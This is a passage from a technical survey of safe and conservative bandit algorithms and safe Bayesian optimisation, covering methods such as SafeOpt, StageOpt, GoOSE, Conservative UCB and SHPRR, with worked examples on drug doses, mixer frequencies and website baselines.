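Only the 150 mg dose is within both limits. It accounts for more than 80% of $H$ because it is 3.5 points inside one limit and 4.1 inside the other, so most of the work goes into confirming that it is within them rather than into rejecting the other four doses. Determining whether every dose is safe would raise the total from about 1,730 to 4,500, mainly because the 25 mg dose is so close to both limits.

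Every method compared in the simulation found the right dose, and Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm needed the fewest tests. They excluded the reward-first plan because it did so badly. After rejecting 300 mg, that plan has to distinguish 75 mg from 150 mg, whose response rates differ by 0.4 percentage points, and this takes about 62,500 units for each dose.

The simulated noise had variance 1, but a yes-or-no outcome has variance of at most 0.25, so a real comparison would need at most about a quarter as many tests. The example also fits the model poorly because its rates come from patients, and nobody could give patients unsafe doses as freely as a chemist tests compounds.

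### When one trial measures both

If each trial returns both reward and cost, every trial of an unsafe and inferior arm adds evidence that it is unsafe and that it is inferior, so the learner does not have to choose which to test. The amount of evidence also depends on how reward and cost vary together. *Constrained Best Arm Identification* (Lardy, Katsimerou and Koolen, 2025) covers this case and gives a method that matches the lower bounds for three models: normal noise with known covariance, normal noise with unknown covariance, and bounded outcomes of any distribution.

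Suppose that in the first model an arm's reward is 0.1 too low and its cost is 0.1 too high, with noise of scale 1 in both. If the noise is independent, each trial gives 0.01 units of evidence against the possibility that the arm is safe and at least as good as $a^*$. If the correlation is 0.5, as it might be when patients who respond strongly also suffer more side effects, the evidence per trial doubles to 0.02. If the correlation is −0.5, it falls to 0.0067. A learner that treats reward and cost as independent would therefore test too long when the correlation is positive and might stop too early when it is negative.

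*Constrained Pure Exploration Multi-Armed Bandits with a Fixed Budget* (2022) sets the number of trials in advance. An example is choosing the investment portfolio with the highest mean return within a risk limit. In *Learning the Best Under Constraints* (2026), Hu, Zhou and Hu look for the best safe treatment for each type of patient, where the learner chooses both the treatment and the type of patient to sample. They prove a lower bound and give an algorithm that reaches it.

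### Several rewards and a reason for each rejection

Sometimes there is no single reward to maximise. In early vaccine research, for example, researchers measure several immune responses without yet knowing which protects best. Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2025) study this setting in *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback*. The learner must find every safe arm that no other safe arm matches or beats on all measures. In one version, it must also label each rejected arm as unsafe or as dominated by a safe arm.

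If an arm is both unsafe and dominated by a safe arm, either label is correct. With $n$ such arms there are $2^n$ correct sets of labels, and the difficulty of the problem depends on the set that is easiest to verify. In each round, the e-cAPE algorithm tests the arm whose status is least settled and the possibly safe arm that comes closest to dominating it, without going through all these sets. The main term in its bound is never larger than that of a two-stage plan, and can be smaller by an arbitrarily large factor.

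Kone and colleagues also simulated the arthritis trial, setting a minimum of 40% for both effectiveness and the absence of toxicity. In their simulation, the 75 mg dose was close to the limit and worse than the 150 mg dose. Over 500 runs, e-cAPE needed fewer trials than the two-stage plan, which had to determine whether 75 mg was safe. e-cAPE also did better in a simulation of 20 COVID-19 vaccine strategies.

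These labels give a doctor a reason for each rejection, but an arm labelled as dominated may be safe or unsafe. A doctor who needs to know which would have to return to feasible-arm identification and do the extra testing needed to identify every safe arm.

### Tests that a safe learner cannot run

All these sampling plans rely on trials of unsafe arms. In the four-arm problem, at least 477 of the 583 tests are on arms 2, 3 and 4, none of which is safe. A learner that must be safe in every round could run none of those tests. If arm 1 were its safe starting action, it could play arm 1 forever and have no regret, but it could never confidently identify arm 1 as the best safe arm, because it could not test whether arm 2, which has a reward of 0.9, is safe.

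A learner that only counts violations, as in doubly optimistic play, could test the unsafe arms. If each test counted as a play, those 477 tests would add about 54 to its violation. But separate tests of risk make little sense when each trial is also a decision. For example, a patient who takes a drug receives both its benefit and its harm, while a test that measures only risk earns no reward.

BESIDE allows one way to avoid this, because its test actions need not be among the candidate arms. If some safe actions that together cover every direction are known in advance, the learner can test only those and still identify the best arm. With the three drugs from earlier, it could test each at dose 0.1 and use the results to choose from a list of larger doses. Each trial would give a hundredth of the information of a trial at dose 1. SafeBAI-Linear avoids most of this loss of information by raising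 the test doses as evidence of safety accumulates, but BESIDE has no such step.

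## Safe optimisation when reward and risk are unknown smooth functions

A learner that may play only safe actions has to predict whether an action is safe before trying it. Safe-LUCB and SafeBAI-Linear assume that harm is linear, so doubling a dose doubles the harm. Many problems do not have this form. When doctors choose a pattern of electrodes to stimulate a patient's spinal cord, or engineers tune the controller of a flying robot, nobody knows in advance how reward and risk depend on the choice. Safe Bayesian optimisation assumes mainly that both are smooth, so that similar actions have similar results.

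### Predicting untried actions

The usual model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. The experimenter chooses a kernel $k(x,x')$, which sets how closely the function's values at $x$ and $x'$ are related. A common choice is $\exp(-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2)$, where $\ell$ is called the length scale. After some trials with results $y$ and noise of scale $\sigma$, the value at any action $x$, tried or not, has a normal distribution with mean and variance

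$$m(x) = k(x)^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad s^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x)^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} k(x).$$

Here $K$ contains the kernel values between the past trials, and $k(x)$ contains those between $x$ and each past trial. If the standard deviation $s(x)$ is 1 everywhere before the first trial, one almost noise-free trial reduces it to 0.20 a fifth of a length scale away, but only to 0.80 at one length scale and 0.99 at two.

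The confidence interval at $x$ is $m(x) \pm \beta_t s(x)$. It holds for every action in every round, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$\beta_t = B + \sigma\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \log(1/\delta)\big)} .$$

The constant $B$ is a known bound on the function's norm, which measures how much the function varies relative to the kernel. The information gain $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ trials could give about the function. For the kernel above with $d$ inputs, $\gamma_t$ grows only like $(\log t)^{d+1}$.

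### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known method. In that paper, an action is safe if its reward is above a threshold. The steps below use a later version that measures safety with a separate cost function. The learner starts with at least one safe action and knows $L$, the most that the cost can change per unit of distance between actions. In each round, it does the following.

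1. It certifies an action $x'$ if some action $x$ that it has already certified has an upper cost bound of at most $\tau - L|x-x'|$.
2. It lists the possible maximisers, which are the certified actions whose upper reward bound is at least as high as every certified action's lower reward bound.
3. It lists the possible expanders. These are the certified actions that would let it certify something new if their cost turned out to equal its lower bound.
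4. It plays the action on either list with the widest confidence interval.

The second list is needed because optimism about reward is not enough to enlarge the certified set. In a simulation with 100 random functions, each with 100 starting points, Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a learner that always played the certified action with the highest upper reward bound. That learner sometimes got stuck because its rule did not favour testing low-reward actions at the edge of its certified set, even when better actions lay beyond them. After 100 trials, SafeOpt had found better actions on average.

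### The region a safe learner can reach

Suppose an engineer is tuning the frequency at which an industrial mixer shakes its tank, on a scale from 0 to 10. The risk is the stress on the frame, which must not exceed 1. The stress is 0.2 up to frequency 2, rises steadily to 1.4 at frequency 5, where the frame resonates, and falls back to 0.2 at frequency 8. The safe frequencies are therefore 0 to 4 and 6 to 10. The engineer knows only that frequency 1 is safe and that stress changes by at most 0.8 per unit of frequency.

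If the engineer can measure stress to within 0.1, the certified set grows like this:

| Highest frequency tested | True stress | Highest frequency certified |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.2 | 1.88 |
| 1.88 | 0.2 | 2.75 |
| 2.75 | 0.5 | 3.25 |
| 3.25 | 0.7 | 3.50 |
| 3.50 | 0.8 | 3.63 |

The steps keep getting shorter, and the certified set never extends past 3.75, where the true stress is 0.9. The actions that a learner can certify in this way, given measurements accurate to within $\epsilon$, form the reachable region. SafeOpt's guarantee applies to this region and not to the whole safe set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every action it plays is safe, and after $t^*$ trials the certified action with the highest lower reward bound is within $\epsilon$ of the best reward in the reachable region. The number $t^*$ is the smallest that satisfies

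$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{t^*}} \ge \frac{8\,(n+1)}{\epsilon^2\log(1+\sigma^{-2})},$$

where $n$ is the number of actions that the learner could reach with exact measurements.

### Two safe regions with a gap between them

Now suppose that, among frequencies up to 4, the mixing quality is highest at frequency 3, where it is 0.6, but that it reaches 1 at frequency 8. Frequency 8 is the best safe action, but a safe learner that starts at frequency 1 cannot find it.

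The reason is that a second mixer could behave identically up to frequency 4 but have stress that keeps rising beyond it. Every frequency above 4 is unsafe on this second mixer, so a learner that satisfies round-by-round safety ever plays one with probability at most $\delta$. The two mixers produce the same data until the first such play, so the learner also stays at or below frequency 4 on the first mixer with probability at least $1-\delta$.

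This limits both goals, however many trials the learner runs. On the first mixer, it loses at least 0.4 in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$ and is at least 400 after a thousand rounds. It also cannot reliably identify the best safe action, because that action is 8 on one mixer and 3 on the other. Whatever it recommends, it will be wrong about half the time or more on at least one of them.

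*BOATS* (2024) demonstrates the same difficulty with SafeOpt. Settings ranged from 0 to 16 and were safe from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15. SafeOpt found the best setting in the first safe region but never reached the best one overall, at 14.

One remedy is a better starting set. If the engineer also knew that frequency 9 was safe, the learner could explore both regions. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses results from earlier, related tasks to choose the starting set.

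Another remedy is to accept a weaker safety guarantee. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) treats an action as safe if an optimistic bound on its safety value meets the safety threshold. This lets the search jump between regions, but the resulting guarantee is very weak. If the bound is one standard deviation above the predicted safety value, an action that only just meets the threshold has a 16% chance of being safe. Any optimistic bound of this kind guarantees at most a 50% chance.

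### StageOpt

SafeOpt compares the width of a reward interval with the width of a cost interval, which makes little sense if they have different units, such as degrees and newtons. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, which avoids the comparison by expanding the safe set before maximising reward. StageOpt first plays only expanders, choosing the one with the most uncertain cost each time. It then switches to GP-UCB, the standard optimistic method for Gaussian processes, and plays the certified action with the highest upper reward bound.

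The first stage is guaranteed to cover the reachable region within a number of trials whose bound has the same form as $t^*$. The second stage is then guaranteed to find an action whose reward is within a chosen tolerance $\zeta$ of the best in that region, after a number of trials of order $\beta^2\gamma/\zeta^2$. Every action in both stages is safe with high probability.

In simulations with 25 by 25 grids of actions, StageOpt enlarged the safe region at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good actions sooner. Sui and colleagues also tested it on a patient with paralysed limbs, in 564 trials of spinal cord stimulation over ten weeks. They aimed to improve the patient's grip without causing pain or other side effects. StageOpt used no unsafe stimulation pattern, and after about 400 trials its patterns worked better than the physicians' best choice. These results are encouraging, but they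 come from a single patient, and the analysis assumed that the patient's response did not change over the ten weeks.

### Trials spent on the boundary

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) object in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* that SafeOpt and StageOpt explore the whole reachable region, whether or not it matters for the reward. In one of their examples, StageOpt keeps testing actions near the safety limit even though the best action is already in the set certified as safe.

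Their alternative, GoOSE, adds a safety check to an ordinary optimiser that does not account for safety. Like ROFUL, it keeps a set of actions certified as safe and an optimistic set of actions that might still prove safe.

1. The optimiser proposes an action from the optimistic set.
2. If the action is certified, the learner plays it and gives the optimiser the result.
3. If not, the learner picks targets that would help it to certify the proposal. It then plays the most uncertain certified action that could show one of those targets to be safe.
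4. It repeats step 3 until it has either certified the proposal or ruled it out. A ruled-out action leaves the optimistic set, and the optimiser makes a new proposal.

In the worst case, GoOSE needs as many safety trials as full exploration, but it runs them only when a proposal requires them. After at most $t^*$ safety trials, the optimiser behaves as if it had been given the reachable safe set at the start. If the optimiser is GP-UCB, total regret is therefore at most GP-UCB's regret within that set plus the loss from $t^*$ safety trials. For a fixed tolerance, this regret grows more slowly than $T$, although it is still measured against the best reachable action.

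Turchetta and colleagues found that GoOSE had lower average regret than SafeOpt and StageOpt on random functions of one and two variables. The difference was larger with two variables, where more of the boundary is irrelevant. On maps of Mars, where a rover had to avoid steep slopes, GoOSE needed 30% as many samples as a full-exploration method to find a first safe path. GoOSE would save much less in the mixer example, because frequency 8 looks promising until the learner has explored the boundary near 3.75 and shown that it cannot certify a way there.

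Later work applies the same idea to systems that move. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) presents a method that plans towards a goal in the optimistic set and stops exploring once it achieves its objective. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends goal-directed exploration to environments where the same action can have different outcomes.

### Knowing when the search is finished

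In principle, a learner using SafeOpt can stop once no possible maximiser or expander has a confidence interval wider than $\epsilon$, and its recommendation then satisfies the guarantee. This stopping rule is seldom usable, because the learner must narrow the interval of every expander, including those that lead to no useful actions, and the constants in the theory are very large. With noise of scale 1, 100 reachable actions and a tolerance of 0.1, $t^*$ is at least about 117,000 times $\beta^2\gamma$.

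The confidence multiplier in the 2015 paper adds to the problem. After 100 trials with $\delta=0.05$, it exceeds 360 standard deviations even if the information gain is only 1. The newer formula for $\beta_t$ gives about 4 if $B$ and $\sigma$ are also 1. Turchetta and colleagues used 3 in their experiments.

Experimenters therefore use a rule of thumb to decide when to stop. In the StageOpt simulations, the first stage ended once the safe region had not grown for 10 trials, or after 80 trials in total. The region may still be able to grow after such a plateau, because a learner may need many trials at the boundary before it can certify the next action as safe.

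*Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) presents a SafeOpt-type method that needs less computation, and proves that it stops after a bounded number of steps with a nearly optimal action in the reachable region. The method in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) stops when no candidates remain and returns the certified action with the highest lower bound on reward.

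For problems without a safety limit, *Regret-Based $(\epsilon,\delta)$-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) bounds the reward lost by GP-UCB's latest choice in each round. These bounds hold in all rounds at once, so the learner can stop as soon as the current bound falls below $\epsilon$. A safe learner could use such a test inside a fixed certified set, but the test would not show whether a larger set contained a better choice.

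As with unrelated arms, low cumulative regret does not guarantee the best possible final recommendation. In *Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees*, Kim, Hong and Lee (2026) therefore occasionally replace the optimiser's choice with an exploratory one, to avoid leaving large areas untested. This improved the final recommendations of existing methods. The paper does not consider safety limits, which would restrict exploratory choices to the certified set.

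### The assumptions behind the safety guarantee

All these guarantees depend on the confidence intervals, and so on $B$, the bound on the unknown function's norm. Nobody can measure that norm directly on a machine or a patient. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that SafeOpt-type methods cannot at present ensure safety in practice while they rely on such a bound. Practitioners usually substitute a hand-chosen multiplier of 2 or 3, which has not been proven to guarantee safety.

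*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes an alternative called LoSBO, which certifies actions using only the slope bound $L$ and a bound on the noise. The learner uses the Gaussian process only to choose which certified action to try next, so a wrong model slows the search but doesn't make it less safe. An engineer may well know how quickly stress can change with frequency, but the method would still be unsafe if $L$ were set too low.

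The noise may also violate the assumptions. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) allow noise that varies between actions or has occasional extreme values. They estimate a bound on the noise from samples and include it in the confidence intervals. They prove safety and optimality, but in general not convergence in finite time. They tested the method by using it to tune the controller of a simulated robot arm.

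### Regret bounds for smooth functions

SafeOpt and StageOpt aim to recommend one good action, so their guarantees do not limit the reward lost along the way. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, proved a regret bound for a method that extends Safe-LUCB to smooth functions. Their SGP-UCB plays random actions from the starting set for $T'$ rounds and then applies GP-UCB inside the certified set. With high probability,

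$$R_T \le D\,T' + \sqrt{C\,T\,\beta_T^2\,\gamma_T}, \qquad T' \approx \frac{8\sigma^2\beta_T^2}{\lambda\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $D$ is the largest difference in reward between two actions, $C$ depends only on the noise, and $\lambda$ is the information that an average random trial gives about the least explored feature of the cost function. The second term is the usual regret of GP-UCB. Iwazaki (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*, has since shown that, without a safety limit, GP-UCB's regret is of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithms if the function is a random draw from a known and sufficiently smooth Gaussian process.

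SGP-UCB competes with the best action whose safety gap is at least $\epsilon$, wherever that action is. This doesn't contradict the mixer argument, because SGP-UCB requires much more of the starting set. Suppose the engineer knew that stress was a quadratic function of frequency and that frequencies 0, 1.5 and 3 were safe. Three measurements determine a quadratic, so the learner could predict the stress at frequency 8 without crossing the gap. The prediction's error would be about 22 times as large as that of each measurement, so reaching the same accuracy would take about 500 times as many trials.

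More flexible functions require more starting actions. A linear cost with $d$ inputs requires $d$, while the kernel above requires on the order of $(d+\log(T/\epsilon))^d$. These actions must also differ enough from one another that $\lambda$ is not tiny.

Amani and colleagues tested the effect of the starting set on random problems with 100 actions and 500 rounds. With a large starting set, SGP-UCB had lower regret than StageOpt and a version of SafeOpt, which often could not reach the best action. SGP-UCB did badly when the starting set was small. StageOpt did comparatively well with a medium-sized one. When they removed the random phase, regret grew almost in proportion to time in every case.

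### What monotonicity adds

Losalka and Scarlett avoid the need for a demanding starting set by assuming that risk rises with one of the inputs. In the mixer example, suppose the engineer can also set the power. More power puts more stress on the frame, and at zero power every frequency is safe. The learner can then turn the power off, move to frequency 8 and raise the power gradually, without crossing the unsafe gap.

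Smoothness lets the learner move only from a safe action to its neighbours, so an unsafe gap can block it. With monotonicity, the safe powers at each frequency form a single interval starting at zero, and the learner can reach all of them. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* proves this for any continuous monotone cost. The learner also doesn't need a list of expanders, because it can always enlarge the certified set by raising the power.

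That paper's algorithm, M-SafeUCB, finds the highest certified power at each frequency and plays the most uncertain of these combinations. It assumes that reward and cost are the same function, as when doctors look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. All points on the safety boundary are then equally good, so mapping the boundary adds little to the regret. The paper proves that the regret is of order $\gamma_T\sqrt T$, up to logarithms and for a fixed $B$, and that the learner also maps the whole boundary to an accuracy of order $\gamma_T/\sqrt T$. Neither bound depends on the number of actions, unlike SafeOpt's $t^*$.

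When there is no safety limit, some methods reduce regret to order $\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$ by working in a few large batches. This approach is hard to apply to the safe problem because the learner can enlarge its certified set only at the end of each batch.

If reward and cost are different functions, exploring the boundary can be expensive. M-SafeOpt, from *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, therefore raises the power at a given frequency only if a better action might lie above the current limit. It needs two more constants: the most that reward can rise per unit of power, $L_r$, and the least that cost must rise, $L_c$. Its regret is of order

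$$\Big(1+\frac{L_r}{L_c}\Big)\Big(\beta^r_T\sqrt{T\gamma^r_T} + \beta^c_T\sqrt{T\gamma^c_T}\Big),$$

where the superscripts refer to the reward and cost models.

The ratio converts uncertainty about risk into lost reward. Suppose the risk interval at the highest certified power has width 0.1. Suppose also that each unit of power raises risk by at least 0.5 and reward by at most 2. The true risk is then at most 0.1 below the limit, so the power is at most 0.2 too low and the learner loses at most 0.4 in reward. If risk could stay almost flat as power rose, a small error in the risk estimate could leave a large range of safe powers uncertified, and the bound would be useless. The paper argues that a condition of this kind is unavoidable in general.

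In the same paper's experiments, some methods did well on one goal but not the other. In one version of the two-drug trial, the learner had to find the best safe dose of one drug for every dose of the other. A version of SafeOpt and a method that sampled the most uncertain safe action both ended with good recommendations, but their average regret, unlike M-SafeOpt's, did not fall towards zero.

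## Limiting losses against a trusted baseline

A company that tests new versions of its website already has one that works, and a hospital that tests new treatments already has a standard one. In both cases, a trial does harm if it performs worse than the existing option, called the baseline. The learner therefore does not need to measure harm separately from reward, and it can always safely choose the baseline.

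If the limit applies to total losses, the learner also doesn't need to rely on smoothness or a linear model to approach risky actions in small steps. If mean rewards are never negative, trying a new arm once can lose at most one round's reward. The learner can therefore try any arm, however unlike the others, as soon as the limit leaves room for that loss.

### Saving credit and spending it

Under the percentage limit of Wu and colleagues, the learner's credit after $t$ rounds is the amount by which its total mean reward exceeds the required fraction $1-\alpha$ of the baseline's:

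$$Z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} r(a_s) - (1-\alpha)\,r_0\,t .$$

A baseline round adds $\alpha r_0$ to the credit, while a round on another arm $a$ changes it by $r(a)-(1-\alpha)r_0$, so an arm slightly worse than the baseline can still add credit. The learner does not know $r(a)$, so it must use a lower bound on the credit. Conservative UCB, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, does the following in each round.

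1. It finds the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, as ordinary UCB would.
2. It calculates the least credit it could have after playing that arm. For this it values the new pull and every past pull at the arm's current lower confidence bound, or at zero if the bound is negative.
3. If the result is zero or more, it plays the arm. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

Suppose the baseline has a mean reward of 0.5, the company tolerates a 10% loss, and the one new arm has a mean of 0.6. The table uses noise of scale 1 and a two-sigma interval, and assumes that each average equals the true mean.

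| Trials of the new arm | Lower bound on its mean | Possible shortfall | Baseline rounds needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.80 | 36 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 6.25 | 125 |
| 44 | 0.30 | 6.67 | 133 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 5.00 | 100 |
| 178 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The new arm never causes a loss relative to the baseline. The learner plays the baseline about 133 times only because it cannot yet rule out a loss, and this adds about 13 to its regret. After 44 trials of the new arm, the lower bound rises fast enough that further trials need no more baseline rounds. A bad arm would require more baseline rounds. If the arm's mean were 0.4, the learner would need 500 of them to cover 100 trials.

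Wu and colleagues suggest that when the algorithm must be cautious, it should play the arm with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the baseline. This choice is at least as safe and gives at least as much reward, but they argue that it improves regret by at most a constant factor.

### How much the limit adds to regret

The simplest safe plan, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to play the baseline until the credit covers the worst regret that UCB could have over the whole run, and then to switch to UCB. Since that regret grows like $\sqrt T$, a run four times as long needs an opening phase twice as long. The regret of BudgetFirst is of order $\sqrt{KT}/(\alpha r_0)$ for $K$ alternatives to the baseline. For Conservative UCB it is, up to logarithmic factors,

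$$\sqrt{KT} + \frac{K}{\alpha r_0} .$$

The limit thus multiplies the regret of BudgetFirst but only adds to that of Conservative UCB. A more detailed bound shows what the addition depends on. If $\Delta_0$ is the baseline's own value gap, the added regret is of order

$$\frac{1}{\alpha r_0}\sum_{a}\frac{\Delta_0}{\max\{\Delta_a,\; \Delta_0-\Delta_a\}},$$

again up to a logarithm. It is small if the baseline is nearly optimal and most alternatives are clearly bad, because the learner loses little while playing the baseline and soon discards the bad arms. Having to learn the baseline's mean reward along the way leaves the order of the bound unchanged.

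Wu and colleagues also prove that, in a long enough run, any method that respects the limit has an expected regret on some problem of at least about

$$\max\Big\{\frac{K}{51.5\,\alpha r_0},\; \frac{\sqrt{KT}}{7.2}\Big\} .$$

Some added regret is therefore unavoidable, but it often matters little in the worst case. With four alternatives, a baseline of 0.5, 10,000 rounds and a tolerance of 10%, the first term is 1.6 and the second is 28. The first term is larger only when the tolerance is below about 0.6%.

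The lower bound holds even if the limit applies only at the end of the run. In simulations, though, a method that had to meet the limit only in the last round did much better than Conservative UCB, because it could explore early. Enforcing the limit in every round can therefore hurt performance in practice, although it does not change the worst-case rate.

### Baselines that differ between users

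A company may show different users different pages, so the baseline's reward changes from round to round. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues adapt the method to this case in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*. Their algorithm, CLUCB, plays the optimistic action of a linear bandit if the running total of reward would meet the limit under every parameter vector in the confidence set. Otherwise, it follows the baseline.

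CLUCB follows the baseline in only a finite number of rounds, however long the run. After $m$ optimistic rounds, the uncertainty about their total reward is of order $d\sqrt m$. Over the same rounds, the tolerated loss and the improvement on the baseline together grow in proportion to $m$, so they eventually exceed the uncertainty for good. If the baseline's reward is always at least $r_{\min}$ and its value gap at least $\Delta_{\min}$, the number of baseline rounds is at most of order

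$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha r_{\min}\,(\alpha r_{\min}+\Delta_{\min})},$$

up to logarithms that do not involve $T$. The remaining regret is the usual $d\sqrt T\log T$. If the company doesn't know the baseline's reward, the bound has $(\alpha r_{\min})^2$ in the denominator, so a large gap between the baseline and the best action no longer reduces it.

Kazerouni and colleagues tested CLUCB on 100 actions with four features, using the tenth-best action as the baseline. CLUCB stayed within the limit throughout 1,000 simulated runs. The ordinary method, LUCB, broke the limit in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when the tolerance was small. CLUCB also had lower regret at the start because the baseline was much better than the actions LUCB tried early on. Its average regret later approached that of LUCB.

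### Mean rewards and actual earnings

These methods calculate credit from mean rewards, which may differ from the money a company receives. For example, if the baseline earns 1 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise, a company that plays only the baseline for 100 rounds expects to earn 50 and must earn at least 45. It has about a 14% chance of earning less than 45, even though it runs no experiments.

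*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards actually received, with health care and investment as examples. It assumes that the baseline gives a known, constant reward. Without an assumption like this, no learner could guarantee staying within the limit, because if every arm can give zero reward, the learner might be below the minimum after one round.

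### When every round must meet the fraction

A limit on the total protects the company better than it protects its customers. After 900 patients on the standard treatment, a 10% tolerance would permit 100 worthless treatments in a row. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* therefore studies a stricter limit, under which every action must satisfy

$$r(a_t) \ge (1-\alpha)\,r_0(t),$$

where $r_0(t)$ is the baseline's mean reward in round $t$. The learner cannot save credit from one round to the next. This is round-by-round safety with reward in place of cost, and the learner again needs a linear model to predict the rewards of untried actions.

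The best action has at least as much reward as the baseline, so its reward is at least $\alpha r_0(t)$ above the required minimum, and the learner can certify that the action is safe after finitely many trials. Under a separate limit on cost, the best action can lie exactly on the boundary.

The paper's algorithm, SCLTS, uses Thompson sampling inside the certified safe set. It does so only once it has enough data in every direction to be sure that the best action is in the set. Until then it plays a mixture

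$$(1-\rho)\,x_0 + \rho\,\zeta$$

of the baseline action $x_0$ and a random vector $\zeta$ of length 1. If the reward vector has length at most $S$, the mixture loses at most $\rho(r_0+S)$, so a share of $\rho=\alpha r_0/(S+r_0)$ is always safe.

In one of the paper's simulations, the baseline's reward is 0.5, $\alpha=0.2$ and $S=1$, so the random share is one fifteenth. The mixture's reward stays above the minimum of 0.4, but the random part gives only 1/225 as much information as a full-size random action would. SCLTS stayed within the limit in all 3,000 rounds shown and moved to better actions as its estimates improved.

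SCLTS plays the mixture only on the order of $\log T$ times, and its regret is of the same order as without the limit on losses. But if the baseline may already be optimal, halving the tolerance $\alpha$ multiplies the bound on the number of these rounds by 16, compared with four for CLUCB. The factor is larger for SCLTS because the mixture's random share shrinks along with the margin that the learner has to detect.

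*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the same limit for learners that work on several tasks. Das, Radji and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation*, relax it for field trials in which each farmer should do nearly as well as under current practice. They allow violations and count them, with a slightly poor harvest counting the same as a failed one. Their algorithm, Dri-MED, has an expected number of violations of order $d$, up to logarithms.

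None of these methods determines when the company can end its test and name the best website. Wu and colleagues considered best-arm identification for their imaginary company, but pointed out that it may take too long if the two best options are nearly equal. Later work on identification limits both the length of the test and the loss.

### Identification with a budget for losses

Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer (2026), in *SHPRR*, study a learner that must name the best of $K$ arms after at most $T$ pulls. Its total loss against the baseline must never exceed a budget $B$. If $y_s$ is the reward received in round $s$, with rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is

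$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}(r_0-y_s) \le B \quad\text{for every round } t .$$

They call this a regret budget, although it measures losses against the baseline, not the best arm. The learner knows the baseline's mean reward but can't play the baseline, so it can't build up an allowance for later losses that way. The whole budget is available at the start, while the loss allowed under the percentage limit grows over time. With a baseline of 0.5 and a 10% tolerance, Conservative UCB could be 384 behind the baseline only after 7,680 rounds, whereas a learner with $B=384$ could lose that much in its first thousand rounds.

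Their method builds on Sequential Halving, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh introduced in 2013. Sequential Halving divides the pulls equally among $\log_2 K$ phases. In each phase it pulls all the remaining arms equally often, then drops the half with the lower average rewards. With 256 arms and 50,000 pulls, each of the eight phases has 6,250 pulls, so each arm gets about 24 in the first phase and the two remaining arms get 3,125 each in the last.

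*Best Arm Identification with Resource Constraints* (Li and Cheung, 2024) extends this to pulls that use up resources such as money. Its algorithm, SH-RR, also divides each resource equally among the phases, and a phase ends when it runs out of either pulls or resources. SH-RR never uses more than the total supply. *Learning with a Budget* (2026) repeats this guarantee for the same algorithm.

### Why exploration gets cheaper

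Unlike money spent on a pull, a loss against the baseline can be negative. Suppose the baseline's mean is 0.8 and an arm succeeds 90% of the time. Each success adds 0.2 to the remaining budget and each failure takes away 0.8, so a pull adds 0.1 on average. The theory behind SH-RR requires that no pull add to the budget. Applying it here would mean counting the failures and ignoring the successes, so the same arm would appear to use up an average of 0.08 per pull.

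Losses also fall as the learner drops poor arms, because the average loss per pull is the baseline's mean minus the average mean of the remaining arms. Trap, one of Nouli and colleagues' test problems, has one arm with a success rate of 0.9, 31 arms at 0.8, and the rest at 0.1. The next table assumes 256 arms, a baseline of 0.8, a budget of 384, and phases that always keep the best arms.

| Phase | Arms | Average cost per pull | Budget, $\alpha=0$ | Budget, $\alpha=0.5$ | Budget, $\alpha=0.9$ |
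|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 0.612 | 48 | 120 | 179 |
| 2 | 128 | 0.524 | 48 | 85 | 96 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.348 | 48 | 60 | 52 |
| 4 | 32 | −0.003 | 48 | 42 | 28 |
| 5 | 16 | −0.006 | 48 | 30 | 15 |
| 6 | 8 | −0.013 | 48 | 21 | 8 |
| 7 | 4 | −0.025 | 48 | 15 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | −0.050 | 48 | 11 | 2 |

From the fourth phase on, exploration causes no loss against the baseline on average, so the learner needs budget only to cover an unlucky run of failures. Dividing the budget equally among the phases therefore leaves much of it in these later phases, where it is least useful.

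SHPRR, short for Sequential Halving with Proportional Regret Rationing, gives more of the budget to the early phases. A phase with $n_q$ arms receives

$$B_q = B\,\frac{n_q^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}} .$$

Here $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the tolerance in the percentage limit. With $\alpha=0$ every phase gets the same amount, as in SH-RR, and with $\alpha=1$ the amounts are proportional to the number of surviving arms. Each phase has three steps.

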